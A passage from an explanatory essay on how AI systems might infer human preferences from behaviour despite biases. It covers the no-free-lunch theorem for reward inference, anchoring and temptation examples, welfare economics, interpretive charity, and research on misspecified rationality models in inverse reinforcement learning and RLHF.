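| Nadal to Federer | 64% | 81% | 88% |
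| Nadal to Djokovic | 65% | 71% | 92% |
| Federer to Djokovic | 76% | 82% | 88% |
| Andy Murray to Djokovic | 58% | 72% | 87% |

On this assumption, the servers are far too pessimistic. When the researchers assumed instead that the server plans only for the current point, the inferred beliefs were close to the actual chances. By their measure of fit, planning for the point best explained four of the ten pairs, planning for a single serve three, and planning for the whole game one. For the other two pairs, a flexible description of the serves that assumed no planning fitted best. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the servers choose well given what they believe, and that most of the loss comes from false beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths.

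So even when the goal is fixed, the beliefs that the observer infers depend on how far ahead the observer assumes the player plans. The serves alone also don't determine the beliefs. In these models, a server who mixes directions must think that they are about equally good, but he could think so whether he expected to win most of his points or very few. The researchers narrowed the possibilities by fitting the beliefs to the results of the points as well as to the serves.

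By contrast, *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) analysed nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates were very close to what the theory predicts. Much of the disagreement may come from how the studies treat earlier serves. Anderson and colleagues allow the chance of winning a point to depend on where the server aimed his previous first serves. When they left this out, they found significant differences in that chance for only two of their ten pairs.

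A reviewer also objected that players know things the records don't show, such as how tired they are. Anderson and colleagues replied that their recommended serves do better on average even without this information. They admit that only a field experiment could confirm the gains, and that opponents would eventually adapt to the new serves.

The assumption that the server only wants to win could also be wrong. A server with accurate beliefs might serve the same way if he also cared how he won his points, for instance because he enjoyed hitting wide serves or surprising people. Even a mild preference would be enough, because each poor choice of direction only slightly lowers his chance of winning the point. The effect becomes large only over a game, where raising his chance of winning each point from 50 to 55 per cent raises his chance of winning the game to about 62 per cent. Such a preference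 is hard to believe of Nadal, given the prize money at stake, but it would be plausible in someone who plays with friends on Sundays.

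## What assumptions single out one set of values, and are they value judgements?

When a colleague puts salt in her coffee, everyone at the table assumes she meant to add sugar. People make judgements like this all day and mostly agree about them. This agreement is puzzling because the theorem that any values fit any behaviour applies to human observers as well as machines. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions, beyond a preference for simple explanations, that they haven't learned from observation. These normative assumptions are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational.

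The claim about learning goes slightly further than the theorem. A child sees other people's behaviour, but she also knows some of her own wants directly, and she can guess that other people are like her. That guess is also an assumption, but she could make it without an innate, detailed theory of human error.

Armstrong's *Three anchorings* illustrates the agreement with chocolate. Almost everyone calls it a bias when the digits of people's social security numbers affect what they will pay for chocolates, as in the anchoring experiment described earlier. Armstrong expects more disagreement about whether it is a bias to pay less when the seller is rude. Hardly anyone would call it a bias to pay more for delicious chocolates than for disgusting ones. All three cases show the same pattern of behaviour, in which one detail changes and the price changes with it, so the pattern can't be what people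 are agreeing about.

There is also evidence that people disagree about how to explain behaviour. Joan Miller, whose comparison of Americans and Indians came up earlier, attributed their different explanations of the same behaviour to "contrasting cultural conceptions of the person" rather than to differences in information or reasoning. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that basic intuitions about rationality vary between cultures, and that people have blind spots about their own biases. People seem to differ over which sensible explanation to give. Presumably nobody in either country explained behaviour by supposing that people always do what they want least. So people may well share enough assumptions to rule out the absurd planners, but disagree about many of the cases where a machine would need help. The assumptions they share could also be wrong.

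### Assumptions about error

The most common assumption is that people are nearly rational. It rules out the reversed planner, but it can't account for systematic mistakes. Armstrong's *Anchoring vs taste* describes someone who watches a film clip and then says what she would pay for a bar of chocolate. In one clip, a character spins a wheel that lands on either £0.01 or £100. In the other, a character bites into the bar, which either has nuts or doesn't. She offers £1 after the low number or the plain bar, and £3 after the high number or the nuts. Random errors wouldn't depend on the wheel's number, so an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality has to conclude that she values chocolate more after a high number, just as she values it more with nuts.

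Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that many everyday decisions are too hard for anyone to make optimally. They favour models of resource rationality, in which people make good use of limited time and thinking power. A shopper who doesn't know what a bar costs might do well to treat a number she has just heard as a hint. Under this assumption, some apparent biases are reasonable shortcuts, but it requires a standard for how well a shortcut works. Armstrong and Mindermann note that many biases might be optimal in our ancestors' environments, but that using this as the standard would treat what evolution selected for as our own goals.

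Another option is to list the known biases and correct for them. Armstrong's *Toy model of preference bias and extra information* describes a buyer at a chocolate auction where the best strategy is to bid what the chocolate is worth to you. The buyer values one kind at €40 and the other at €30, and is prone to anchoring. Suppose that he prefers milk chocolate and that hearing a number moves his bid by €5. His bids are then:

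| | After a high number | After a low number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Milk chocolate | €45 | €35 |
| Dark chocolate | €35 | €25 |

An analyst with anchoring on her list of biases will correctly recover the €40 and the €30. An analyst who lists "favouring milk chocolate" instead will infer that any chocolate is worth €40 to the buyer after a high number and €30 after a low one, and that a bias adds €5 for milk and subtracts €5 for dark. Both accounts fit all four bids exactly. The bids determine the size of each effect, but the analysts decided which effect was the bias before they saw any bids. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn, such a list also depends on what psychologists happen to have discovered so far, and the method will treat any bias they have missed as something the person wants.

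Instead of writing a list, designers can supply labelled examples of mistakes, or records of people pursuing goals that the designers already know, and let a machine learn the pattern. Suppose a company wants to show its users less clickbait and asks its staff to label posts that people click on but wouldn't really want to see. The staff could label photographs of dogs just by looking at them, but to label clickbait they have to judge what users want, relying on their usual assumptions. Their labels settle the clear cases and perhaps others like them, but not how to extend the pattern to a case such as the rude seller, where the labellers themselves would disagree.

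### Trusting what people say on reflection

We could also ask people what they want when they are calm and well informed, and let their answers overrule their behaviour. This gives the expected answer for chocolate, because most people would call the effect of the wheel a mistake if someone showed it to them. It also gives an answer for the woman at the buffet, if she says the next morning that she wishes she had taken the salad.

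The method assumes that people know why they choose things, which isn't always true. Lars Hall and colleagues (2010) let people taste two jams and pick their favourite, then secretly switched the jams and asked them to explain their choice. People gave reasons for choosing the jam they had turned down.

It also assumes that a person's calm opinion has more authority than what she wants at the time. The economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, consider cases like that of the student who planned to write her essay early but changed her mind when the moment came. Some people would trust her plan, because she made it before temptation set in. Others would trust her later choice, because she can fully appreciate a reward only when it is in front of her. Asking her which choice she would rather live by doesn't settle the matter, because she has to answer before the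 moment arrives. Her answer is therefore another choice made in advance, and can't show that choices made in advance deserve more trust. If we then asked her to choose between that answer and the choice it overruled, the same doubt would apply to her new answer, and to every answer after it.

### Setting some choices aside

Bernheim and Rangel try to do without hidden preferences. They describe each decision by the available options and by "ancillary conditions", features that may affect the choice but that the analyst doesn't count as making the outcome better or worse. They then say that x is unambiguously chosen over y if the person never chooses y when x is available. They prove that this relation has no cycles, so a series of changes that each count as improvements can't lead back to the start. In any choice the analyst has decided to count, the relation also never ranks another available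 option above the one the person chose, and of all the relations with that property it ranks the most pairs of options.

Suppose the analyst treats the number on the wheel as an ancillary condition. If a bar costs 80p, the woman buys it whatever the number was, so buying is better for her. If it costs £4, she never buys it, so not buying is better. At £2 she buys it after the high number but not after the low one, so the rule doesn't rank either choice above the other. Nuts don't create a conflict like this, because the analyst counts bars with and without nuts as different options. Numbers and nuts are treated differently only because the analyst chose to count nuts, but not the number, as part of the option.

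To draw this line, Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if someone else made the decision for her. The colour of a car is part of the experience of owning it, whoever chooses it. Having just heard a number is a condition of making the choice, so it no longer applies to her if someone else chooses. This test seems right for the wheel, but it is harder to apply to the rude seller. If a friend did the shopping, she wouldn't have to meet him, but she might still dislike giving him her money. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts may draw the line in different places, and say that common sense should be enough for an arbitrary number.

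The analyst can get more verdicts by discarding choices the person made without understanding her options. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of Americans in Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know the traffic comes from the right. They would discard this choice and consult the choices the same people make when paying attention. They define a mistake as a choice made under suspect conditions that conflicts with choices made under better ones, and they would use evidence from psychology and neuroscience to decide which conditions are suspect. The woman at the buffet knows what cake and salad are, so under this rule her choice stands unless there is evidence that the sight of cake disrupts how she processes information, as Bernheim and Rangel argue drug cues do in addiction.

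The rule therefore depends on noticing when people weren't paying attention. Patel (2025), in *Price-Based Attention and Welfare*, studies shoppers who all value a good equally but ignore anything above a certain price, which varies between shoppers. He proves that they can be indistinguishable from fully attentive shoppers who value the good differently. Suppose that 6 in 10 shoppers buy something at £2 and only 4 in 10 at £3. The 2 in 10 who drop out may value it at between £2 and £3, in which case the price rise costs each of them less than £1. Or everyone may value it at £5 and those who drop out may be ignoring it at £3, in which case each of them loses £3. If an analyst didn't know that one of these shoppers was ignoring the good, the rule would lead him to conclude from her never buying at £3 that she is better off without it at that price.

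Economists have met the same problem in pension plans, where employees tend to stay with whatever contribution rate their employer sets as the default. Goldin and Reck, in *Optimal defaults with normative ambiguity*, show that the best policy depends on why they stay. If changing the rate is a real burden, the employer should choose a default that few people will want to leave. If employees stay by mistake, it may be better to make them choose. In a preliminary version with data from American pension plans, Goldin and Reck find that the best policy switches when 6 to 9 per cent of the apparent cost of opting out, or about $120 to $180, is a real cost to employees. These figures imply that employees act as if opting out cost about $2,000. An employer has to decide how much of that $2,000 is a real cost, because it can't tell from employees' choices of contribution rate.

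Weaker assumptions can still narrow down what people want. Suppose 90 in 100 employees join a plan when joining is the default and 40 when it isn't, and nobody always chooses the opposite of the default. Then 40 would join either way, 10 would stay out either way, and 50 would go along with the default. Goldin and Reck, in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, treat consistent choices as evidence of preferences. On that basis, four-fifths of the consistent choosers want to join. To infer anything about what the other 50 want, the analyst needs a further assumption about how people's preferences relate to their sensitivity to defaults.

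### Looking inside the head

Armstrong himself proposes defining preferences by what happens in the brain. In *Anchoring vs taste*, the woman who watches the film clips has two internal parts, a modeller and an assessor, which both receive the clip as input. The modeller sends the assessor a query, the assessor returns a price, and the modeller outputs it. After the clip with the wheel, the query is only about the value of a bar of chocolate, but the assessor has also received the wheel as input, which shifts the price it returns. After the other clip, the query is about the value of a bar with nuts, or of one without.

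Armstrong then adds the assumption that anything important the modeller leaves out of its question is irrelevant to what she values. This implies that the number produces a bias and the nuts are probably a matter of taste. A second agent could announce the same prices but have a modeller that mentions the number and leaves out the nuts. For that agent, the same assumption makes the number a taste and the nuts a bias. Armstrong accepts this conclusion but wouldn't call the agent human.

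The theorem doesn't apply here, because two people with the same policy can have different brains. In the poker example, we could find out which motive Alice had by reading her program. In the wider research programme, which the Future of Life Institute (2019) summarised, an AI system would find a person's many partial preferences and combine them into one utility function. A partial preference is a preference between two imagined situations that differ in one respect, such as preferring being rich to being poor.

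The definition works only if we can tell what a process in the brain represents. It also needs a rule for deciding which preferences in a brain are the person's own. A host planning a dinner has a model of her guest in her head, with likes and dislikes that aren't hers. A critic raised this problem with Armstrong and doubted that neuroscience would soon be able to do what he needed. Armstrong agreed that using neuroscience directly was still close to science fiction, but thought a clear definition would help people see when ordinary methods, such as asking, were likely to fail. He also says that treating these processes as preferences is a choice, and that nothing in the universe forces us to make it.

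### Is the missing premise a value judgement?

David Hume observed that purely factual premises never entail a conclusion about what ought to be, so an argument for such a conclusion needs at least one premise that isn't purely factual. Armstrong and Mindermann present their theorem as an instance of this gap, with behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought". Spizzirri (2026) similarly argues in *The Specification Trap* that someone who ranks one answer above another may be expressing a deep moral commitment, a whim or a misunderstanding of the question, and that the recorded ranking is the same in each case. Designers often assume that people have a utility function and use data to estimate it. Spizzirri regards that assumption as itself a normative commitment.

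But the premise that fills in what behaviour leaves open need not be a value judgement. Ines's umbrella didn't show how likely she thought rain was, and a claim about her beliefs is not a value judgement. "She wants cake" also describes her, and people who think she ought to eat salad can agree with it. Hume's gap is between what she wants and what anyone ought to do about it.

The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, treats values as psychological facts that observers infer from everything else they know. If Ben picks up a tin of anchovies, he may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. Someone who knows that Ben hates anchovies has good reason to suspect a mistake. A person's values are also evidence about their other values. Suppose Miriam would give up 50 units of value to avoid the flu and believes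 that a vaccine cuts her risk from 10 to 4 per cent. Being vaccinated should then be worth 0.06 × 50 = 3 units to her, even if nobody has seen her go to a clinic. In the same way, de Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom.

These inferences assume that people tend to do and want what they believe will get them what they value more deeply. Without that assumption, Miriam's visit to the clinic would also be consistent with her valuing having the flu and always acting against her values. De Font-Reaulx supports the assumption with evidence from neuroscience that the brain computes expected values. This evidence also needs a connecting premise, because measuring a brain signal doesn't by itself establish that the signal is a desire. But scientists often accept such premises. Logic alone doesn't establish that the temperature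 of a gas is the average energy of its molecules, for example, and physicists weren't making a value judgement when they identified the two.

The case for a value judgement is stronger when people's attitudes conflict or haven't formed yet. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, people construct many of their preferences from their reasons and values when they need them. The woman may have no price for chocolate in mind until someone asks, in which case the wheel isn't distorting a true price. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) similarly criticises economists who subtract biases from choices to reveal "true" preferences, arguing that they implicitly imagine a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. *The econ within or the econ above* defends the practice by appealing to structural rationality, which is roughly whether a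 person's attitudes fit together. On that account, no inner agent is needed. But people can often make conflicting attitudes fit together in more than one way, such as by giving up either the craving or the diet.

Suppose a man values smoking because he wrongly believes that it hardly affects his health. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a machine should help him smoke or do what he would want if he knew the truth. Someone has to choose between these even if all the facts about the man's mind are settled.

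### Charity

The philosophers Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett held, in different forms, that being broadly rational is part of what it means to have beliefs and desires at all. On this view, assuming that people are broadly rational is neither a moral judgement nor a discovery about them.

Davidson's *Radical Interpretation* (1973) imagines an interpreter who has to understand a speaker of an unknown language. There are again two unknowns, because what the speaker means by a sentence depends on what he believes, and the interpreter can find out what he believes only by understanding his sentences. The interpreter makes progress by assuming that the speaker is right about most things, such as whether it is raining. Davidson later wrote that such "charity is forced on us", because if we found someone wrong about nearly everything, we would have no reason to think that we had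 understood him, or that he had beliefs at all.

In a 1974 paper with the same title, Lewis asked how the physical facts about a man called Karl could determine what he believes and wants. He proposed that the beliefs and desires we attribute to Karl should give him good reasons for what he does, and should make sense for someone with his life history. Lewis later added that some desires are more eligible than others. For example, we should say that someone wants a long life, rather than that he wants a long life unless he was born on a Monday, in which case he wants to live for an even number of weeks. In Dennett's version, the intentional stance, we treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act accordingly. On his view, if this works reliably, the thing really has beliefs and desires. If two interpretations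 work equally well, Dennett was prepared to say that there is no further fact about which is right.

This is a good answer to the reversed planner. A state that steered someone away from cake at every opportunity wouldn't be a desire for cake, so we don't need evidence that people rarely pursue what they value least. The "ought" in these principles concerns what it makes sense to believe or want, so two people with quite different morals could use the principles to interpret the same person.

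Charity helps much less with the woman at the buffet. If we say she values the cake more, her choice makes sense but her promise to herself looks insincere. If we say she values the salad more, her promise makes sense but her choice looks weak-willed. Either way she has one failing, and we can't tell from the principles which is worse. Interpreters from different cultures may also disagree about what counts as a good reason.

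### Back to the chocolate

Whether it is a bias to pay more after seeing an irrelevant number depends partly on what people think the number means. The encyclopedia article *Anchoring effect* reports that in Dan Ariely's study, people with high social security digits bid 60 to 120 per cent more than people with low ones, but quite a few of them said they believed the number indicated something about the value of the goods. The article also reports that a few studies with plainly random numbers, from a die or a spreadsheet, found no anchoring effect. If telling the woman that the wheel is random makes the effect disappear, she had a false belief, or made a reasonable guess about why someone was showing her a number.

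If the effect survives, we could give her a free bar and offer to sell her a high number to look at before she eats it. If the number really made the bar worth £3 to her instead of £1, she should be willing to pay up to £2 to see it, just as she would pay up to £2 to swap a plain bar for one with nuts. We could also show her how the wheel had affected her price and ask whether she wanted to change it. Most people would probably refuse to buy the number and would correct their price. Someone who bought high numbers, enjoyed her chocolate more afterwards and was happy to keep doing this would have an unusual taste.

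Those on the empirical side can therefore explain why the number and the nuts differ without a special rule for either. One general premise, that people tend to seek out what they value, is enough to connect the results to her values. A sceptic could still say that she values high numbers and is biased against buying them. No result would refute this, and Armstrong and Mindermann are right that the premise that rules it out doesn't come from the data. An interpretationist would reply that the sceptic has to add a second error to explain away the evidence for a single one.

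If the woman would pay to avoid the rude seller and stands by that when we ask her, then she has a preference about whom she deals with, and the lower price reflects it. But she might say that a seller's manners shouldn't affect what she pays for chocolate, and go on paying less. More facts about her might not settle what she values then, and they might not at the buffet either. A brain scan could show a strong craving when she sees the cake and equally strong regret an hour later. Whoever stocks her pantry would still have to decide whether to act on the craving or the regret. We could ask her, but her answer might depend on whether the cake was in front of her.

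## How well do models of human error work, and what happens when they are wrong?

Suppose the designers of the smart pantry accept that some of its owner's choices are mistakes, and model how she makes them. They might assume that she gives in to temptation, or that she often has false beliefs about her options. Researchers have tested models like these mostly on simulated people, because they can program those people's values and then check whether a method recovers them.

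### Temptation and false beliefs

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman built a program that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together. The main bias was hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, and a larger k means a more impatient person. With k = 1 and steps of a day, $110 tomorrow counts as $55, so the person takes $100 today. But the same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because the first counts as $3.44 and the second as $3.23.

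In one example, Alice heads for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. A nearer branch sells the same doughnuts, so her route makes little sense if she wanted a doughnut all along. Suppose a doughnut is worth 10 to her and k = 1, so that something d steps away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its value. The nearer branch is 3 steps away, the branch she passes is 4 and the café is 6. When she sets out, the nearest doughnut counts as 10/4 = 2.5 and the café counts for a seventh of its value, so she heads for the café only if it is worth more than 17.5. At the door of the second branch, the doughnut counts in full and the café, now 2 steps away, counts for a third of its value, so she goes in only if the café is worth less than 30. The program runs this kind of calculation over many combinations of values and biases. Two main explanations remain. Either Alice acts very erratically,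 or she prefers the café and didn't foresee the temptation.

Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop, which suggests that she expected the shop to tempt her. But if her route also passes a closed noodle shop, she may have wanted noodles and thought that shop was open. The program keeps both explanations and gives each a probability.

Alice and Beth were invented, so Evans and colleagues compared the program's answers with the judgements of human volunteers. In one experiment, 120 people were told that the diner knew all about the restaurants and had gone to the café before. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. In another, 50 people saw a diner end up with doughnuts on two trips out of three. The program gave a 59 per cent probability that the diner preferred the café,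 and 54 per cent of the volunteers thought the diner preferred it.

That is 27 people out of 50, nearly an even split. The result still suggests that people don't simply equate what someone chooses most often with what she values most. But agreement with human judges shows only that the program and the judges make similar assumptions, and Evans and colleagues wanted a better standard in future work.

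### When a known bias helps

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, asked how much harder it is to infer a person's values when the person is biased and the observer knows exactly how. They simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including impatience, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. Seven of the eight, at the right strength, made the person's values easier to infer than if the person were perfectly rational. They had expected a perfectly rational person to be the easiest to understand.

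In one simulation, a driver has to merge into traffic. If she plans seven steps ahead, she merges between two other cars whichever of four reward functions she has, so an observer learns almost nothing about which one she has. If she plans only three steps ahead and cares enough about speed, she swerves off the road to overtake. Watching the short-sighted driver gives the observer about one bit of information, as much as narrowing the four reward functions to two.

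The advantage depends on knowing the bias. Chan and colleagues found that an observer who treats biased people as Boltzmann-rational can do worse than one who ignores their behaviour and keeps an initial guess about what they value. For example, suppose a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she can't see a larger one further away. An observer who assumes she can see both will conclude that the distant reward isn't much larger.

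More encouragingly, knowing the type of bias but not its exact strength was often enough to beat the Boltzmann assumption. Researchers have continued to add detail to such models. For instance, *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) includes the limits of people's attention.

### Learning the bias from data

Someone still has to decide which biases to put in the model. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* by learning the bias from behaviour. They describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work. A system that attributed the delay to impatience might infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

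Any values can fit a person's behaviour if nothing is assumed about how the person plans, so Shah and colleagues still needed assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar environments. This doesn't exclude someone who always aims for the worst outcome, so the researchers also assumed either that the observer already knows the person's rewards in some tasks or that the person plans nearly optimally.

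They tested both versions on simulated people in small mazes, with a neural network as the planner. In the first version, the network learned how a person plans from 7,000 examples with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. In the second, they trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together to fit the person's behaviour. The table gives the percentage of the available reward that an optimal planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards.

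| Method | Average over 12 kinds of people | Optimal person | Boltzmann-rational person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network, assuming optimal planning | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Network, assuming Boltzmann rationality | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Network, learning from known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Network, learning from a near-optimal start | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| Network, learning without that start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
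| Exact calculation, assuming near-optimal planning | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

Learning the bias worked better on average than assuming a planner that was often wrong. But the network was only a rough planner, which reduced performance by about 10 percentage points when the person was optimal. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias, at least with the networks of 2019. The exact calculation avoided that loss, but its performance fell sharply when the person made random errors it didn't allow for.

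Better networks could reduce the approximation error, but they might not fix the method that scored 2.6. That method had 8,000 examples and the same network as the others, and lacked only the initial push towards good planning, which is one of the assumptions that can't be learned from behaviour.

### People who are still learning

Shah and colleagues admitted that people probably have different biases in different tasks. People also change as they gain experience. Someone new to the buffet may try everything before settling on a favourite, and an observer who treats her first choices as evidence of settled tastes will misjudge what she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, by Karim Abdel Sadek, Mark Bedaywi, Rhys Gould and Stuart Russell, studies an observer who sees what such a person chooses but not how much she enjoys it.

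The weaker of the paper's two models, described earlier, assumes that her average loss shrinks towards zero. In the paper's terms, she is a no-regret learner, which means that her total shortfall over T choices, compared with making the best choice every time, must grow more slowly than T. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the shortfall is at most √T, she loses at most 100 over 10,000 choices, or 0.01 per choice.

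The observer can then simply assume that whatever she chose last time is best, and do almost as well as she does. Each guess after the first loses exactly what her previous choice lost, so the observer's total loss is at most hers plus 1 for the first guess, when there is nothing to copy. If she faces several situations, the observer keeps a separate guess for each, and the extra loss is at most 1 per situation.

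But the observer may not learn how much she values each option. Suppose she takes cake every evening. Cake may be worth 1 to her and salad 0, or both may be worth 0.5. She has no regret in either case and behaves identically. An observer who guesses 0.75 for cake and 0.25 for salad is wrong by 0.25 about each food, and any other guess does worse in one of the two cases. Watching her for more evenings doesn't reduce this error. For the same reason, no method is guaranteed to recover how often she would choose each food if she made Boltzmann errors.

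The paper's other model adds this missing information. The person chooses with Boltzmann noise based on her current estimate of each option's value, and her estimates approach the true values. She still sometimes takes worse options, but less often the worse they are. The observer can therefore estimate how much worse they are by counting all her choices so far and applying the Boltzmann formula in reverse.

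Suppose that cake is really worth 1 more than salad to her, but for the first 100 evenings she thinks they are equally good and picks at random. After that she takes cake 73 per cent of the time. If the observer knows that σ = 1 and counts every evening equally, the estimated difference is about 0.89 after 1,000 evenings and 0.99 after 10,000, as the bias from the early choices fades. The paper proves that the average error shrinks to zero in general, as long as the probabilities of the rarest choices don't get too close to zero. This condition matters because a small error in the estimated frequency of a very rare option causes a large error in its estimated value.

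However, the observer must know the noise level, and still faces the ambiguity that exists even when the person is rational. The paper also assumes that the person's estimates approach her true values. It therefore can't help with the woman who gives in to cake every evening and regrets it, because the observer would conclude that she had learned to love cake.

### Correcting for biased raters

A similar problem affects the training of language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the response they prefer from each pair. Developers fit a reward function to these choices, usually with the Boltzmann formula, and train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The formula's rationality parameter β is 1 divided by the noise level σ, and developers normally use the same β for every comparison.

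In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) give each comparison its own β. Another language model estimates the probability that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The higher the probability, the lower the β, and the less that choice influences the reward function.

One example is Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate. Many people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Suppose that raters choose the wrong answer three times for every time they choose the right one. If β, which measures how reliably raters choose the answer with the higher reward, is fixed, the best fit gives the wrong answer a reward that is higher by (ln 3)/β. That is 1.1 if β = 1 and 11 if β = 0.1, so no fixed value can correct the mistake.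 If β can differ between comparisons, the right answer gets the higher reward when β for the correct choice is more than three times β for the wrong choices.

Before this training, a small language model gave the unbiased answer 42.4 per cent of the time on a dataset covering 29 biases. After training on comparisons in which three-quarters of the choices were biased, it did so 1.8 per cent of the time with a fixed β and 67.6 per cent with an adjusted β. When half of the choices were biased, the figures were 47.9 per cent with the fixed β and 82.7 per cent with the adjusted one. Adjusting β barely changed the model's score on a separate test of truthfulness.

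However, Horter and colleagues simulated the biased choices instead of collecting them from real raters, and used questions on which they could label one answer as less biased. They also needed 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge where it was systematically wrong. Compared with a fixed β, the correction added over 80 percentage points where the judge identified the biased answer more than 85 per cent of the time, but at most 1 point where its accuracy was below 55 per cent.

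Shah and colleagues tried to learn a complete planner from behaviour. This method avoids that, but the judge must be able to identify mistakes. Doing so is fairly uncontroversial in the Linda problem, because probability theory determines the correct answer. If a rater prefers a flattering response to a blunt one, however, the judge has to decide whether that preference is a bias or reflects what the rater wants. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that overruling people's stated preferences could be paternalistic.

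### Which errors are harmless?

No model of human error will be exactly right. Skalse and Abate point out that a full account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. We therefore need to know which of a model's errors matter.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine an observer with unlimited data who assumes the wrong rationality model and finds a reward function that would produce the person's behaviour if that model were right. A model is robust to an error if every reward function the observer could find this way is equivalent to the true one. The model must also be able to produce the observed behaviour, and must give an equivalent reward function when it is correct. They use two standards of equivalence. The looser one requires two reward functions to have the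 same best policies, and the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

By the looser standard, the Boltzmann model requires only that the person has some chance of taking every action and that the actions she takes most often in each situation are the best ones. It doesn't matter if she makes more errors when she is tired. But the woman who usually takes the cake and regrets it fails the second condition, because her most frequent choice isn't her best one.

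By the stricter standard, the Boltzmann model can safely be wrong only about the noise level, σ. Suppose cake is worth 1 more than salad to the woman and σ is really 0.5, so she chooses cake 88 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes that σ is 1 will infer a difference of 2. The observer will double every other difference too, so the ranking of policies stays the same. This error is harmless if the pantry serves only her, but if she shares it with a housemate whose noise level the observer has got right, her wishes will count for twice as much as they should.

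Neither standard allows a wrong discount factor. Suppose a woman can have a reward worth 3 today or one worth 4 tomorrow. By her own values, a day's delay should reduce a reward to 0.9 of its value, so tomorrow's is worth 3.6 and she should wait. But she is short-sighted and acts as if the factor were 0.5, so tomorrow's reward seems worth only 2 and she tends to take today's, which seems better by 1. An observer who knows that tomorrow's reward is worth 4, but wrongly thinks she acts on a factor of 0.9, would have to infer that today's is worth 3.6 + 1 = 4.6 to explain her choices. An assistant that relied on this figure would help her take today's reward when it should help her wait.

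Skalse and Abate prove that the guarantee fails for any error in the discount factor, however small, unless her actions make no difference to what happens next. It also fails if the observer is wrong about where her actions lead. If the observer models her as perfectly rational, any error in that model breaks the guarantee.

These results are less alarming than they sound, because the test is pass or fail and ignores how much harm an error does. If the woman acted on a factor of 0.89 instead of 0.9, tomorrow's reward would seem worth 3.56 instead of 3.6. The observer would endorse the wrong option only if today's reward was worth between those two figures, and she would then lose less than 0.04. Skalse and Abate expect small errors to have small effects in such cases, but didn't analyse this in the 2023 paper. Over long periods, however, small errors add up. A reward of 1 at every step forever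 is worth 100 with a discount factor of 0.99, but 50 with 0.98.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a reassuring result for one kind of small error. The demonstrator is slightly mistaken about her objective, but her behaviour still fits a reward function close to the true one. As data accumulate, the inferred reward works about as well in new environments as she would herself.

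### How far can a small error spread?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measure the size of the errors in the rationality model and the inferred reward, instead of asking whether two reward functions are exactly equivalent. The error in the rationality model is its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's real behaviour, which is zero if the model predicts her choice probabilities perfectly and grows as the predictions get worse. The error in the inferred reward is the squared distance between its parameters and the true ones.

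Their first result is that when actions can vary continuously, a model can be as close as we like to the person's real behaviour, in every situation and for every reward function, and still lead to a large error in the inferred reward function. For any set of observations, there is a possible person for whom the squared error is more than half of its largest possible value.

For example, suppose a woman chooses how sweet to make her coffee on a scale from 0 to 1. She likes it unsweetened, but has a fixation on an extremely narrow range around 1. The range is so narrow that she rarely chooses a sweetness within it, so a model that leaves out the fixation predicts her coffee almost perfectly. But an observer who uses that model and has seen her make only one cup, with a sweetness of 1, will wrongly infer that she likes her coffee very sweet.

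Hong and colleagues construct the person after seeing the data and place a quirk at exactly the observed actions. They consider this unlikely in practice, and I think they are right. The example also works only if the observer is unlucky, because most other cups would have shown what she likes.

Their second result gives a condition that rules such people out. Behaviour must be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards by at least some amount c as the parameters change. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. Under this condition,

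average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence of the model.

With unlimited data, the observer picks the reward that fits best under the wrong model, so that reward fits at least as well as the true one does under the same model. But it can't fit better than the person's real choice probabilities. The gap in fit between the inferred and true rewards is therefore no larger than the divergence. Log-concavity means that fit worsens quickly away from the best-fitting reward, so a small gap in fit implies a small distance between the two rewards.

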